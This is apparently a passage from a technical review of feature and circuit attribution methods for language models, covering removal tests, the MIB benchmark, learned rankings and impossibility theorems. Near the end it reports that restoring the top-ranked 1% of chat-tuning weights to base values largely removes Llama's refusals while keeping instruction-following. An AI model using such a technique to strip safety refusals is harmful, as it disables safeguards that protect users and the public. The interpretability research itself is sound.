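In the first row, changing the method turns strong evidence for the explanation into a result worse than chance, even though the model, texts and ranking are the same. The change moved 5 of the 28 attention rankings across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. Neither method is clearly right. Deletion leaves fragments unlike normal text, especially when most of a long review is removed, and replacement words may carry some signal of their own. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap between them as real uncertainty about the explanation.

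Under deletion, 18 of 56 rankings had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those 18 were gradient rankings. In some cases the gradient ranked words such as "a" at the start of a sentence above words that expressed an opinion. But half of the 18 had win rates of 45% or above, so those nine are better described as close to chance than as misleading. The lowest win rate was 29.5%, which is harder to describe as close to chance.

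Checking whether the highlighted words look sensible is a poor substitute for these tests. In three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with words that people had marked as important.

When an attribution ranks a model's internal components, the random sets used as a control should also have the same mix of component types as the top-ranked set. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, so a random set of ten components contains fewer than one MLP layer on average. A ranking with five MLP layers in its top ten could beat random sets just because whole MLP layers have more effect than single heads. Drawing five random MLP layers and five random heads would give a fairer comparison.

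Circuits are as sensitive to the method of removal as input words are. Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that the faithfulness scores of circuits shift with the ablation method, meaning how the test disables everything outside the circuit. A small example shows why. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4, with 3 from the circuit and 1 from everything else. With average activations, these parts would contribute 2.5 and 0, and with activations from a corrupted prompt they would contribute −3 and −1. Replacing everything outside the circuit gives

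(3 − 2.5) / (4 − 2.5) = 0.33 with averages, and

(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75 with the corrupted prompt.

The circuit and the target are the same in both lines.

### Testing on a different target

Testing a ranking against the same target that produced it is circular. A good score shows that the gradient predicted changes in that target, but it does not show that the target captures the behaviour. In the three capitals example, the ranking by the logit of Paris would score perfectly even though it is misleading.

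A researcher can avoid circular testing by using a quantity that played no part in the ranking. If the ranking was based on a logit difference, the researcher could measure accuracy or KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, or examine the text the model writes. The test should also use new prompts, because a ranking can fit peculiarities of the prompts that produced it. A poor result on the second quantity doesn't always mean that the ranking is wrong, since the two quantities may reflect different behaviours, but it limits what the researcher can claim.

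### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which lets researchers compare methods for finding circuits on the same terms. It has four tasks (indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions) and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt, which supplies the replacement activations. Researchers can develop methods on public data, but the leaderboard uses a private test set.

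The benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and measures the faithfulness f of each. It then calculates two scores. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, so higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, so lower is better. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is suited to finding the parts that help a model do a task well, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on that task, including what it does badly.

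Suppose four heads contribute 4, 3, 2 and −5 to a logit difference of 4, and we add them to a circuit one at a time:

| Order of heads | Faithfulness with 0 to 4 heads | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| By signed score: 4, 3, 2, −5 | 0, 1, 1.75, 2.25, 1 | 1.38 | 0.63 |
| By absolute score: −5, 4, 3, 2 | 0, −1.25, −0.25, 0.5, 1 | −0.13 | 1.13 |

The second order correctly puts the head with the largest effect first, but it does worse on both scores. Edin and colleagues object to CMD because it can in this way penalise a method for finding strong negative components.

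A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A higher CPR means some circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model, usually because they leave out parts that oppose it. A random order still gets about 0.25, because faithfulness has to rise from near 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. The area under that stretch is its width, 0.5, times its average height, also about 0.5.

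This benchmark measures faithfulness by the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the counterfactual one, so a method that ranks components by logit difference has an advantage over one that uses KL divergence. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of target is perfect and that the target, like the counterfactual prompt, helps to define the task. For example, if the counterfactual prompt replaces one of the names in an indirect-object prompt with a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

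The benchmark also includes a check that avoids this problem because it doesn't require choosing a behavioural target. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to do the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified in advance. Since they knew which connections belonged to the circuit, they could measure how well each method ranked those connections above the rest. But a circuit designed in advance may be tidier than one that develops in ordinary training.

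### Learned rankings

In the original comparison, attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best at finding circuits. A learned method, introduced in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), now leads by a wide margin. It starts every component's score at zero and then trains the scores. At each step, it picks a circuit size at random, keeps the highest-scoring components close to their original activations, and moves the rest towards their counterfactual values. It then measures the logit difference and adjusts the scores to increase it.

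The method still uses gradients. On average, its first training step gives the same ranking as a version of integrated gradients that puts more weight on the middle of the path. Later steps compute each gradient with many other components already replaced, so the scores can reflect how components work together. On the official leaderboard, its circuits of connections scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

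Those circuits make the right answer several times more dominant than it is in the full model, so the score doesn't measure how closely they copy the model. Arora and colleagues also point out that CPR gives little weight to small circuits, and that very high faithfulness at one size can hide low faithfulness at another. They therefore add *compactness*, the share of prompts on which the original answer beats the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale to give small circuits more weight.

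The averages below are for an extended set of tasks, ten for heads and MLP layers and eight for neurons:

| Ranking | CPR, heads and MLP layers | Compactness, heads and MLP layers | CPR, neurons | Compactness, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Gradient times input | 0.71 | 0.27 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.17 | 0.50 | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 1.67 | 0.52 | 6.22 | 0.56 |

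The learned ranking has by far the best CPR, but on compactness it barely beats integrated gradients for heads and MLP layers and does worse for neurons. A version that trained more often on small circuits reached a compactness of 0.62 for neurons, slightly ahead of integrated gradients, but its CPR fell to 3.9. The learned ranking is still the best single choice here, but its advantage is much smaller than on the leaderboard if the aim is a small circuit that gives the right answer.

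Arora and colleagues use the name "gradient times input" for attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two prompts' activations. For heads and MLP layers, it did worse than a random order on four arithmetic tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. Its CPR was 0.14 on each task, compared with 0.17 to 0.18 for the random order and 0.91 to 1.20 for integrated gradients. For single neurons, the same one-step method scored at least 1.00 on all four tasks.

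Arora and colleagues found that the weak gradient methods ranked attention heads much as the learned method did, but their results differed for MLP layers. This fits the earlier comparison with exact patching, in which attribution patching was least accurate for MLP outputs. The collapse is therefore a reason for caution about scoring whole MLP layers with a single gradient, but it doesn't show that gradients fail on arithmetic in general.

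Arora and colleagues also compared different numbers of steps for integrated gradients. On the original benchmark tasks, going from five steps to ten raised the average CPR for heads and MLP layers by 0.47, but thirty steps brought no further gain. For connections, they saw little difference between five and ten steps, and Hanna and colleagues had found five enough in GPT-2 small. Ten steps is a sensible minimum to try when scoring whole components in a newer model.

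Exact patching of one component at a time did worse than ten-step integrated gradients on this benchmark. Like Hanna and colleagues' hypernym experiment, the benchmark tested components working as a set rather than individually.

The same study contains a direct test of circular evaluation. Arora and colleagues trained the learned ranking with different targets and scored each version in the same two ways:

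| Training target | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The logit difference target scores clearly best when the test also uses the logit difference, but all three targets tie on compactness, the accuracy-based measure. The low CPR for KL may not be a failure, because KL training rewards circuits that match the full model, and a perfect match would score about 1. Compactness is only a partly independent test, since it depends on the sign of the same logit difference, but the target's apparent advantage still disappears under it.

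The form of a removal test can also make it circular. Rankings did better when the test treated the top components the same way training had, whether by keeping them or replacing them. When Arora and colleagues set activations to zero instead of replacing them with activations from a counterfactual prompt, gradient methods that had done well lost much of their advantage.

Their work on refusal provides a more independent test. They ranked the weight changes that turned a base Llama model into a chat model, using a judge's ratings of the model's answers as the target, and restored the top-ranked 1% of weights to their base-model values. The 8-billion-parameter model largely stopped refusing on held-out prompts from the same benchmark and on a different benchmark. Its score on an instruction-following test, which was not used in the ranking, fell only from 74.7 to 71.7. Restoring 1% of weights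 chosen by a version of integrated gradients also removed most refusals, but the instruction-following score fell to 47.5, a difference that a test of refusal alone would mostly have missed.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some questions cannot be answered with any attribution method that is both complete and linear, however carefully the user applies it. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change in the output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

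The theorem applies when a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether slightly raising an input feature would raise or lower the model's output. The user's probability of being correct has a minimum over all the models where the output rises, and another over all those where it falls. According to the theorem, these two minimums add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

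A complete attribution method can give a feature the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in that feature. Suppose each model has one feature, with value 1 and baseline 0. Model f is f(x) = x. Model g rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1, so that g(1) = 1. Both outputs increase by 1 between the baseline and the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But raising the feature slightly from 1 raises f and lowers g.

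The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with a simple piecewise linear function outside it, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size.

A score of 1 still exactly matches the removal effect, which is how much the output would fall if the feature moved to its baseline. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out using integrated gradients to estimate removal effects, although interactions between features can still make individual scores wrong. The theorem also concerns the worst case over a class of models, so trained networks could in principle be easier to explain.

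Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to predict, better than guessing, whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on both questions. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

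The theorem doesn't apply to every method or model. The plain gradient answers the question correctly if the change is small enough, and most attribution methods are correct for linear models. The theorem also doesn't apply to attribution patching, because its scores don't generally add up to the total change. Arora and colleagues show that their learned scores are neither complete nor linear, since only the order of the scores matters. A method the theorem doesn't apply to can still be inaccurate, as the arithmetic results for attribution patching show.

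*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are collinear, or closely correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the models 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ make the same predictions but rely on the inputs in opposite proportions. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about at least one of them or leave the two inputs tied. The theorem matters for drawing conclusions about the data or about networks retrained from scratch, but not for explaining one fixed network.

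Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about a model's behaviour near an input by defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. In their experiments, 20 altered copies of an input were enough to establish the correct answer for one feature, so ten features would take 200 runs. Testing every feature this way is practical for tabular data but not for the billions of activations in a language model. There, a gradient ranking can at least help researchers choose a few hundred activations to test.
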